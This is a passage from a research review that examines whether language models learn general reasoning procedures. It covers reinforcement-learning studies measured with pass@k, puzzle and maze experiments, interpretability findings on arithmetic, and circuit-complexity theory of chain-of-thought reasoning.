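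Cai and colleagues found that general training can also help a model solve longer problems than those it was fine-tuned on, which complicates the idea that a model's threshold is set by the hardest example of a task in its training data. They took copies of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, from different points in its original training on text and code, and fine-tuned each on short additions and mazes. The later copies generalised better to longer ones, even though the model could barely do the addition task before fine-tuning. A commercial model has been trained on a vast number of related tasks, so it might solve a puzzle larger than any in its training data without having an algorithm that works at every size.

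### What made extrapolation possible

The clearest successes came when training favoured a method that also worked on longer problems. In the addition experiment, the longer related tasks encouraged such a method. In the search experiment, the bottleneck may have done so by preventing the model from going back to the question for cues. Zhao and colleagues' narrow training sets, by contrast, rewarded a fixed template. Variety alone isn't enough, though. Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 on multiplications of several sizes and showed it the steps, but it still failed on larger ones.

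The successes also have a modest range. Addition extended from 16 digits to about 32, and search from six links to 12. Cai and colleagues' networks failed beyond that point, while Cheng and Zhang didn't test longer routes. Doubling the length is real extrapolation, but a general algorithm should work on much longer problems with only occasional errors.

We can learn more about large models from small models' successes than from their failures. If a four-layer network can learn a search procedure, a much larger network of a similar design can presumably represent one. But a large model with varied training may learn a rule that a small model failed to learn from narrow data. Zhao and colleagues found no sign that size alone prevents such failures, but they trained their larger models on the same restricted examples.

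The kind of worked solution used in training also matters. Most of these models learned to imitate short, correct solutions, or proofs generated by a fixed program. They had little practice in checking their work for mistakes, and none of the five studies trained models by rewarding correct answers, which is how developers train reasoning models.

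## Reinforcement learning studies: new procedures or better use of old ones

Rewarding a model for correct final answers can raise its score without teaching it a new method. Suppose the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) uses a sound method in one attempt out of five and a careless one in the rest. The sound method produces correct answers more often, so training makes the model use it more, and its accuracy rises.

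If reward training does only this, it can reduce a model's errors and so raise its complexity threshold, but it can't teach the model a general algorithm it lacks.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, used the "advantage" formula described earlier to work out how rewarding only the answer affects the working. Suppose sound working leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed working 10% of the time. If a fifth of the attempts contain sound working, the average reward is 0.26. Attempts with sound working then get an average advantage of about +1.46, and the others get about −0.36. Training therefore favours sound working even though the reward depends only on the answer. But it can't do so if no attempt contains sound working.

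### Many attempts at the same problem

To find out what a base model could already do, researchers let it try each problem many times and compute pass@k. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)^k

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test on any attempt, while the trained model has a 90% chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest. On a single attempt, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 1%. If a problem counts as solved when at least one attempt succeeds, the base model catches up at about 69 attempts, and at 100 it leads by 63% to 50%.

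The trained model is still far more useful, because a user who can't check the answers can't tell which of 100 is right. At large k, pass@k measures how many problems a model can ever solve, but it is a poor measure of reliability.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with reward-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. Most of the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained versions did better with few attempts, but the base models usually caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then moved ahead. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at 128 attempts.

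They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model through training on 2,000 competition problems. These are its scores on 821 other problems from the same collection.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Between steps 150 and 450, single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but barely changed on the new ones. By step 450, the model had gone through its training problems about 29 times. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeating a small training set, which a developer could avoid.

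The two models could solve mostly the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model sets an upper bound on what current reward training can achieve.

Their claim that base models consistently win at large k is too strong, though. They trained the same base model with six algorithms, and all six versions scored slightly higher than it did on MATH-500 at 256 attempts (96.4–97.4% against 96.2%). These gaps amount to a handful of problems, so it is fairer to call the result a tie.

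Fine-tuning on worked solutions from a stronger model raised scores at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem. A small model can therefore learn to solve more problems when it is trained on solutions, whereas under reward training it has to find them itself.

### Lucky guesses

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A set of 1,024 random guesses has about a 64% chance of including the right one, so a model can score well at large k without solving the problems. Wen and colleagues argue that this inflates the base models' results. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the working and the answer are correct.

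They applied the stricter measure to Qwen2.5-32B and a reward-trained version of it, with a separate 8-billion-parameter model judging the reasoning. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as before. Under the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, another competition test, and it had no advantage on Minerva, which contains many physics problems unlike those the model was trained on.

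This is a good objection to the AIME results, but it can't explain all of the crossings. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where a guess almost never passes every test case. They also read the base model's working on the hardest questions it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics questions and five of six AIME questions. These samples are small, and a question with one valid solution among hundreds of attempts could still have many correct answers that were lucky guesses. A small judge model may also rate a trained model's working more highly because it is tidier, although Wen and colleagues checked some of the judge's verdicts by hand.

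Another of their findings is less favourable to reward training. After 180 steps, the model almost always answered most of the easier training questions correctly, but a substantial fraction of those correct answers still rested on flawed reasoning.

### Longer training and larger budgets

Liu, Diao and colleagues argued in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier experiments had stopped too soon and covered only one subject. Wen and colleagues report that *ProRL* found new reasoning patterns after prolonged training but also acknowledged some loss on pass@k. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues say that ProRL expanded what the model could solve on puzzles about two-dimensional shapes made of letters, where the base model did poorly.

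Studies from 2026 still disagree, partly because they examine problems of different difficulty. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5%, so these problems were not especially hard for it. During 2,000 further training steps after an apparent plateau, accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the researchers consider a modest but genuine gain in reasoning.

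*What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divides the improvement on physics and competition mathematics into three parts. Trained models finish within their token budget more often, are right more often when they finish, and solve some problems that the base model got wrong in all eight tries. The third part was small. A base model that solves a problem 10% of the time would still fail all eight tries 43% of the time, so this measure should overstate the new abilities gained in training. That makes the small result fairly convincing.

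*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found the opposite in a controlled setting. On its hardest held-out problems, the base model had no practical chance of producing a complete solution even with 1,024 attempts, while the reward-trained model solved them reliably within 16. The researchers also trained a copy to imitate its own successful attempts. That copy improved faster at first, then levelled off, while the reward-trained model kept improving.

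The effect of reward training also depends on how the model was trained beforehand. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying reward training directly to a partly trained language model raised its school mathematics scores, whether it had one attempt at each problem or 32. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reward training only made the model more consistent.

Commercial budgets for reinforcement learning are much larger than those of most of these experiments. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on this stage of training for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026). The report plots the cost against the model's average score over three attempts at programming tasks. This average would rise whether the model had learned new methods or become more reliable with old ones, so it can't show which happened.

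### A puzzle family with no initial successes

The best evidence that reward training can produce a new procedure comes from DELTA, the set of programming problems in *RL Grokking Recipe*. One group is based on Manufactoria, a 2010 game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A factory has only two kinds of working part, one that removes a colour from the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and one that adds a colour to the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text language for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so no solutions existed for a model to memorise.

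In the main experiment, each factory had to accept only tapes containing a given pattern, such as green-green-red-blue-blue. Qwen3-4B, a small model, solved none of the 100 test puzzles with 128 attempts at each. Its average success rate was therefore probably below one in 4,000.

Training with a pass-or-fail reward produced no improvement, because every attempt failed. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no complete solutions. When they went back to the pass-or-fail reward, fewer than 1% of attempts succeeded for about another 450 steps. The success rate then rose sharply, and the finished model solved all of the test puzzles.

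Partial credit can matter a great deal when a solution requires many unlikely choices. If a solution needs ten unusual choices and the model makes each one 10% of the time, the whole solution appears once in ten billion attempts. If partial credit raises each probability to 60%, the solution appears about once in 165 attempts, often enough for a pass-or-fail reward to reinforce it. Calling this "better use of old abilities" would be a stretch, because although the model could already make each choice, it had no realistic chance of making all ten in one attempt.

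The method failed on a harder Manufactoria family, where the model still produced no complete solutions even with partial credit. Practice on easier families helped only when they were closely related. Puzzles about other colour patterns prepared the model for the main task, but equally difficult puzzles about comparing numbers did not. The 100 test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 used in training. The model learned to build factories for patterns it hadn't seen, but we can't tell from this experiment whether it could handle much longer ones.

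### Harder problems, combined skills and new strategies

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested more distant kinds of generalisation with 40 generators of mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 problems at a time and withheld either harder versions, combinations of two skills, or problems that called for a different strategy. DELTA makes the same three comparisons with programs that simulate bouncing balls. After training on 6,000 basic problems of this kind, Qwen3-4B scored 70–85% on new problems at the same level.

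| Withheld from training | OMEGA (mathematics) | DELTA (bouncing balls) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder problems | Up 53 points on logic-grid puzzles, 8 in geometry | 50–75% on easy, 15–50% on medium, under 10% on hard |
| Combined skills | Little or no gain in most cases, 15 points at best | 60–70%, from near zero |
| A different strategy | Near zero in most cases | Near zero |

The gain on logic-grid puzzles is real extrapolation, but only by one difficulty level, since the model trained on levels 1 and 2 and was tested on level 3. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the same training raised accuracy at level 3 only from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 unchanged at 3%. This failure is striking because a short, ancient algorithm solves the problem for numbers of any size.

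A model may also have a procedure and not use it. *OMEGA* examined DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to questions about the rank of a matrix, which standard row operations can always find. As the matrices grew, calculation fell from about 65% of the model's working to under 40%, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The remaining calculations were more accurate, so simple arithmetic slips don't seem to explain these failures. The percentages are approximate because an o4-mini model labelled the working.

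The results for combined skills conflict, probably in part because the two studies combined skills in different ways. A program for a ball in a rotating, moving box can handle rotation and movement with separate pieces of code. *OMEGA* excluded problems that a model could solve by applying one skill after the other. In one case, a model was trained to find common divisors of whole numbers and to find roots of polynomials, but this training did not improve its ability to find the common divisor of two polynomials. The studies also used different models and amounts of training, which may explain some of the conflict.

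In the third comparison, one set of training problems involves counting the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which a solver can do by working through the cases. The test version uses words of length n and n − 1 copies of each of three letters. It is much easier to solve by counting all 3^n words and subtracting the three that repeat a single letter. Training rarely improved accuracy on such test problems and sometimes reduced it. On matrix rank, the base model solved 70% of the unconventional problems, but its accuracy on them fell by 30 points after it was trained on the conventional method.

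### Practice on parts and practice on wholes

Long tasks usually chain simple steps together, so it matters whether a model that has mastered the steps can also chain them. *h1* (2025) trained a model on single problems and tested it on chains. The model solved about 83% of single problems, so if errors were independent, it should have solved 69% of chains of two and 58% of chains of three. It solved 39% and 18%. Carrying a result from one problem to the next seems to be a separate skill, and practising isolated problems didn't teach it. Training on gradually longer chains worked much better.

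*Composition-RL* (2026) reports transfer to chains of problems longer than those in training. Models trained on pairs of linked problems, where the second needs the answer to the first, were more accurate on chains of three than models given the same kind of training without the pairs. Accuracy was 69% versus 40% with 4 billion parameters, and 78% versus 58% with 30 billion. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but training on separate skills helped less with combined tasks.

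Researchers still disagree about whether a model needs to see examples of skills being combined before reward training. Yuan, Chen and colleagues found that reward training can teach a model to combine skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a case where it couldn't without such examples. The researchers rewarded a model for solving chains of three to five small algebra problems. It improved substantially if its earlier supervised training had included chains of two, but not at all if it had seen only single problems. Without the chains of two, the model may have succeeded too rarely for the reward to have any effect, as with the Manufactoria puzzles before partial credit.

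In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) examined the structure of solutions to Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reward-trained models solved problems with more numbers than they had practised on and produced arrangements of operations they hadn't met in training. They learned balanced expressions such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 3) before deeply nested ones, and remained weak at right-nested expressions such as 50 − (3 × (4 + 6)). Two expressions with the same number of operations can therefore differ in difficulty.

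### How far the extrapolation reaches

Reinforcement learning has taught models to solve somewhat harder problems of a familiar kind, longer chains after practice on shorter ones, and at least one puzzle family that the base model had almost no chance of solving. The last result is hard to reconcile with the view that the base model sets a fixed upper bound on ability. Yue and colleagues' finding still looks right for ordinary training on mathematics problems that a model can already solve sometimes, where training mostly makes the model more reliable.

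Neither *OMEGA* nor DELTA found that reward training led a model to replace a practised method with a better one. None of these experiments produced a procedure that was shown to work on problems of every size. The bouncing-ball programs come closest to a direct test, and their success rate fell from at least 70% to single digits over three levels of difficulty. On this evidence, reward training can move a complexity threshold, sometimes a long way, but how far depends on whether the training problems give the model partial successes to build on.

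## Evidence from inside the models and from their written working

Most of the evidence so far comes from models' final answers, which don't show how a model reached them. Researchers can sometimes find out by looking inside the network. They can also edit a model's chain of thought and see whether the answer changes, which tests whether the model uses the written steps to reach its answer.

### How researchers find a procedure in a network

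Researchers usually first look for the components, such as neurons or attention heads, that are active on a task. They then propose a procedure that these components might carry out together, alter one component, and check whether the model's answer changes as the proposal predicts.

Suppose one component seems to represent the last digit of the second number in an addition. Researchers could run the model on 36 + 59 but replace that component's output with the one it produced for 36 + 58. If the component does represent that digit, the last digit of the answer should change from 5 to 4.

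This last test is essential because a network can contain information that has little effect on its behaviour. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, planted mistakes in the written working of Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized model, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict its response from its internal states. The best probe predicted with 86.2% accuracy whether the model would follow the mistake to a wrong answer. But pushing the internal states along a direction that a probe had found didn't change the model's behaviour. Pushing along eight directions at once changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases where the model had followed the mistake.

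### Three accounts of addition

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found an exact procedure in a one-layer network trained to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest. After thousands more passes through the same data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose abruptly to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement "grokking".

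The network had learned to treat each number as an angle on a circle. At frequency k, the angle for a number a is 2πka/113. If x and y are the angles for the two numbers, the network combines their sines and cosines using a standard identity:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives each possible answer c a score, the cosine of the angle for a + b − c. The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right remainder. At a single frequency, the next-best answer scores almost as high, at 0.998, but adding the scores from five frequencies makes the right answer stand out.

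Removing these five frequencies ruined the network's accuracy, while removing the others did no harm. Nanda and colleagues also found that the procedure had been forming gradually before accuracy on unseen pairs jumped. The network's rule covers every pair, but it handles only 113 numbers, so the experiment can't test length generalisation.

When Nikankin and colleagues examined ordinary arithmetic in larger language models, they found rules of thumb instead. To check that these rules produced the answers, they switched off the neurons whose rules applied to a particular problem. Accuracy fell further than when they switched off the same number of other important neurons. In one model that they examined at different points in its training, rules of thumb already accounted for most of the correct arithmetic early on.

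The difference in training may explain the different results. The small network repeated one task thousands of times during training, under a penalty on large weights that favours compact solutions. A language model is trained on arithmetic mixed in with billions of other sentences, and rough rules may predict most of that arithmetic well enough.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers by combining an estimate of the sum with an exact last digit. Lindsey and colleagues also found that its component for 6 + 9 was active when the model predicted dates in a list of journal references. The component stores a memorised fact, but the model can use that fact in text that has no plus sign.

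These three studies no longer describe leading models. They also examined short calculations done without written working, so they don't show whether a reasoning model carries out a general procedure using rules of thumb for the individual steps. A model's written working can also differ from its internal states. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) reports that the internal states can contain the solution even when the written working goes wrong.

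### Mazes solved with the wrong working

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University tested whether a model's written working has to make sense to be useful (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond Semantics*). They trained networks with about 380 million parameters on 500,000 mazes, each on a 30 × 30 grid. Each example included a correct route and a record of the A* search that found it. A* is a standard algorithm that explores the most promising cells first, judging them by the distance already covered and an estimate of the distance left. Because the record follows strict rules, a program could check every line of working a network produced.

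For a second set of networks, the researchers shuffled the records so that each maze kept its correct route but came with a search of a different maze.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | No working | Correct working | Swapped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | Not given | 56.2% | 89.1% |
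| Randomly placed walls | Caves | Not given | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The networks trained on swapped working wrote out a search of the wrong maze but usually gave a correct route through the right one. Reward training didn't reliably make the working more valid. In the network trained on correct working and randomly placed walls, it raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with valid working fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

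Written working can therefore help a network even when it doesn't describe the solution. But these networks may still have solved the mazes step by step. The route is a long list of moves, and the network runs again for each token of it, so it can do some of the reasoning while it writes the answer. Deleting the swapped record just before the network writes the route would show whether the record helps during the test or only helped in training.

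The effect was also weaker in a model with general training. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes and tested it on five kinds of maze. Correct working gave the best results on four kinds, and swapped working did worse than no working on four. On mazes with long corridors, for example, accuracy was 99.3% with correct working, 78.2% with none and 76.6% with swapped working. They consider these results broadly consistent with their main finding, pointing out that the model trained on swapped working did much better than the original model. The comparison with no working is more informative, and it suggests that the content of the working mattered here.

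They also tested whether a network trained on correct search records of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens could solve mazes that needed longer ones. It solved 67.8% of new mazes within the training range, 35.0% of those needing 3,500 to 4,000 tokens and 16.2% of those needing 4,000 to 4,500. A steady error rate per token would have given about 52% and 48% in the two longer ranges. The researchers conclude that the network learned the style of the algorithm but not how it works, and the steep drop just beyond the training range supports this.

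### What happens when the working is missing or altered

Reasoning models do much worse on hard problems without their working. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) let four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters finish their working, then replaced it with filler and made them answer immediately. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, and Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the 2024 AIME fell by 82 points.

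Part of the explanation is that a finished chain of thought usually contains the answer, so erasing the chain also erases the answer. When the researchers kept only the first half of Qwen3-32B's thinking on the 2024 AIME, it got 33.3% of the answers right, and the correct answer already appeared in 38.3% of those halves. Shuffling the sentences of a finished chain did almost no harm, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that gave the answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a similar problem with experiments that corrupt the working. If the working ends with a line stating the answer, models tend to copy that line instead of deriving the answer again.

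The losses therefore show that the models found many of their answers while writing, but they don't show which steps the models needed. The need for working is clearer in He and colleagues' other test, which asked Qwen3 models to follow an object through a series of rotations and name its final orientation out of 60 possibilities. With its full thinking, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. With filler or no thinking, no model scored above 3%, close to the 1.7% expected from guessing. A model might work out a maze route while writing the answer, but it can't do that here because the answer is a single orientation.

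Jia and Mu took problems that Gemma-2-9B had solved, changed a number in one step of its working, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The model then reached a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics questions and 64.5% of the time on harder arithmetic with many steps. Apparently, it could work out easy results again but depended on its written working for hard ones.

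A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs followed planted mistakes less often than Gemma did. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, it reached a wrong answer in 16.8% of cases, against 40.9% for Gemma. Jia and Mu suggest that reasoning training taught it to check its steps. But they planted the mistakes in the solution it wrote after its thinking, so if the original thinking was still in the context, the model could have taken the correct value from there. They tested no models larger than 9 billion parameters.

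Written working could be essential to a model without explaining its reasoning well if the model uses it mainly as memory, as a child uses carried digits in column addition. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) found that removing everything except numbers and symbols from the working made little difference to accuracy. *State over Tokens* (2025) likewise argues that these tokens carry the state of a computation from one run of the model to the next, whatever they seem to mean in English.

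Kambhampati is more sceptical. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, he suggests that reasoning models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data, and compares their working to mumbling to jog one's memory. He thinks most of the time they probably don't learn the algorithm. His explanation fits the swapped mazes well, but the rotation test is harder to explain this way, because each problem is a new sequence and the model has to keep track of the current orientation.

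### Whether self-reflection corrects mistakes

Studies of self-reflection have found that it corrects few mistakes, at least once a model has reached an answer. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), later reflection mostly repeats or supports the first answer and rarely changes it. Training on examples with more reflection did improve accuracy, but by making the first answer right more often.

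*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found that, in a sample from the reasoning model QwQ, the model's checks corrected no wrong answers and changed three right answers to wrong ones. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for changes of approach partway through the working, the "aha" moments that some researchers take as a sign of insight. These changes appeared in about 6.3% of the working produced by reward-trained Qwen2.5 and Llama models and generally didn't improve accuracy.

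These results don't rule out useful checking before the first answer, because a model that notices a wrong move and fixes it at once will appear to have got its first answer right. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) planted one error in a series of arithmetic steps or an equation and asked a small Qwen model to find it, and the model sometimes identified the exact step. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* also examined 62 cases in which QwQ or DeepSeek-R1 had failed to correct a wrong answer. Prompting the models to explain what had gone wrong and change their strategy could help, so they may sometimes fail to correct errors more out of habit than inability.

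### Near-correct answers that trap the process

Models often reason for longer on harder problems. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism for this, based on models that don't write a chain of thought. These models repeatedly pass an internal state through the same layers until their answer settles. The main experiments tested four: Equilibrium Reasoners, Fixed-Point Reasoning Models, the Tiny Recursive Model and Parcae, a language model with 140 million parameters. The tasks were Sudoku, mazes, Countdown and visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1.

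The researchers kept the puzzle and the model fixed, changed only the starting state, and counted how many loops ran before the answer settled. On easy puzzles, nearby starting states took similar numbers of loops. On hard ones, a tiny change in the starting state could greatly increase the number, and a map of the loop counts formed a fractal, with detail that reappeared at smaller scales.

The delays came from saddle points, states that attract the process from some directions and push it away in others. The process slows near them, as a ball rolling over a mountain pass can slow almost to a stop near the top. When Lai and colleagues translated these states into puzzle answers, they found nearly correct solutions, such as Sudoku grids with a repeated digit or maze routes with a dead end.

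They also trained a small looped network to solve sets of eight equations. Early in training, it settled on wrong answers and stayed there. After about 150,000 training steps, it could still get stuck on wrong answers temporarily but no longer permanently, and its accuracy rose abruptly. Getting stuck temporarily was part of this network's learning to escape wrong answers.

This may explain slow reasoning, but it explains collapse much less well. Lai and colleagues excluded cases from their statistics if fewer than 90% of starting states reached the model's final solution, or if more than 1% ran out of loops, so they mainly measured puzzles on which the model eventually settled. Their claim that such slowdowns are inevitable in modern AI models also goes well beyond the systems they tested. Their account also doesn't fit the Apple study, in which Claude tended to keep searching after it had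 found a correct answer.

Longer written working doesn't always mean a harder problem. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' networks, the rank correlation between the length of the working and the difficulty of the maze was 0.98 for familiar mazes but 0.02 for an unfamiliar kind.

### How little of a leading model researchers have examined

Researchers can alter a network's components to show that it uses a procedure on the problems they tested. In Cheng and Zhang's search network, for example, changing the hidden state affected the answer at the step their account predicted. It is much harder to show that a model has no general procedure, since it may use one on other problems or in components that nobody examined.

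Most of these studies used small or mid-sized models. The largest open model in He and colleagues' experiments has 32 billion parameters. Lindsey and colleagues examined a commercial model, but they said their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt took hours of human work. *SCIT* (2026), a study of small models on artificial arithmetic, warns against treating such findings as a guarantee about how deployed models reason.

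Outside researchers can't easily repeat these experiments on the leading models. Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish raw chains of thought, and editing internal states requires access to the weights. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that the Apple results came from a training quirk and that models since GPT-5.5 don't have the problem. The article gives no test results to support this. A developer could test his claim by running the Apple puzzles on a current model and altering moves in its raw chain of thought.

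## Theory: what such models can represent and what they can be guaranteed to learn

A mathematical proof can cover every problem size if its assumptions hold, while experiments cover only the models and sizes that researchers test. Proofs about chain of thought address three questions: whether any setting of a model's weights carries out a given procedure, whether training finds such a setting, and whether the procedure it finds keeps working on longer problems. Most of the older proofs address only the first question.

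### What a model can compute without written steps

Nearly all reasoning models are transformers, which process all their input tokens in parallel. Because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, it does more parallel computation on a longer input but can't carry out more steps that depend on one another.

Computer scientists study this kind of limit with circuits made of simple gates. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, which tests whether more than half of a gate's inputs are 1. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) start from their earlier proof that a transformer answering without intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC0. The proof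 assumes "log precision", meaning that doubling the input length adds only a fixed number of bits to each of the network's internal numbers.

Parity is within this limit. The task is to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. A circuit of fixed depth can do this by combining majority gates to count all the 1s at once.

Tracking shuffled cups is probably outside TC0. Suppose a performer rearranges five cups repeatedly, and we want to know their final order. Counting how often each rearrangement occurs isn't enough, because the same rearrangements in a different sequence can give a different result. A parallel solver can combine neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 rearrangements and more for longer lists. Most computer scientists believe that circuits of fixed depth can't solve this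 problem for lists of every length, though nobody has proved it. Formally, they believe that TC0 is smaller than NC1, a class of problems solvable by circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length.

The limit is tighter if the transformer's internal numbers have a fixed number of bits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that such a transformer can't even solve parity on long enough inputs if it rounds after every addition, as real hardware does.

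### What written steps add

A model that writes out its working can follow the cups one rearrangement per run. It reads the last order it wrote, applies the next rearrangement and writes the new order. Each run does little computation, but the number of dependent steps now grows with the length of the text.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, call this an increase in "effective depth". They studied two tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving sets of linear equations. If the belief about TC0 is right, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can do either task directly at every size, unless its width grows faster than any power of the problem's length. When the model writes out its working, five layers are enough for the arithmetic and four for the equations, and the width can stay fixed. Each step carries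 out one operation and copies the rest, so 2 × (3 + 4) becomes 2 × 7 and then 14.

How much a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal worked this out for inputs of length n.

| Written steps | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Only problems that need very little memory, which probably excludes finding out whether a route exists through a network of one-way links |
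| About n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking five cups |
| Any power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results in the last two rows depend on a construction in which a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. At each step, the transformer writes down what changed. It determines the current contents of a tape cell by looking back for the most recent change to that cell.

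This construction needs several idealisations. Attention must spread equally over exactly the tokens it selects, and the network must normalise its internal values in a slightly unusual way. Numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the text's total length, including the working. The model must also have access to everything it has written, so its memory grows with the problem, while a real model has a fixed context window.

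Li and colleagues' proof requires less precision, only a fixed number of bits. Each token the model writes is the output of one gate in a circuit. But their proof, like Feng and colleagues', allows different weights for every input length, and a separate network for each length isn't a general algorithm. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses the same weights for every length.

Experiments support the basic idea. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on rearrangements of five items. Networks without working mostly scored about 20%, the rate expected from guessing among five answers, while networks with working solved the task. A third group learned to predict the same intermediate results but couldn't read them back while answering. It did worse than the group with working, so the extra information in the training data doesn't fully explain that group's success. Because the researchers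 trained and tested at the same lengths, the results aren't evidence of length generalisation.

These proofs show that, for a list of any fixed size, some transformer can track swaps by writing out its working, so it is hard to attribute the limits on state tracking that *The Deterministic Horizon* measured to the design of transformers alone. But the proofs don't imply that training will produce such a transformer, and Merrill and Sabharwal caution that a model may not learn to use its written steps effectively.

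### Tasks with short programs

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to predict which tasks a transformer will learn to do on inputs longer than those it was trained on. It relies on RASP-L, a small programming language in which each line corresponds to at most one layer of a transformer. A program can apply an operation to every item in a sequence, or gather information from earlier items as attention does. It can't contain loops or branches.

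According to the RASP-L conjecture, a transformer that has mastered its training problems will probably also solve longer ones if three conditions hold. First, a single transformer must be able to represent the correct rule for the next token at every length. Second, a simple RASP-L program must express that rule. Third, the training data must be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the training problems but fails on others. The idea is that the network tends to learn the shortest program that fits its training data.

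Counting meets all three conditions. Given 2 and 5, the model must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and stop. The program finds the two numbers and compares its latest output with the second number. If they match, it stops; otherwise, it adds 1. These steps are the same however long the count is. A transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was almost perfect on counts of 100.

The third condition may explain failures like the one in Zhao and colleagues' shift–shift test, where a simpler rule that sometimes ignored the second instruction also fitted the training data.

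Sorting and finding the most common item also have short programs, and transformers generalise on them. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists addition, parity and copying text with repeated items among the tasks with no known RASP-L program, and says that transformers rarely generalise to longer inputs on them. The researchers call a task hard when they can't write a short program for it, but one may still exist. Whether a short program exists can also depend on the format. Zhou and colleagues rewrote the inputs and the working for addition and parity so that short programs existed, and the models then generalised much better.

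Zhou and colleagues offer the conjecture as a predictive tool and don't claim that a trained network contains the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) suggests that even a short program for a task may be hard to find through training, because a large network with random starting weights probably mixes many computations together.

### The barrier to general written reasoning

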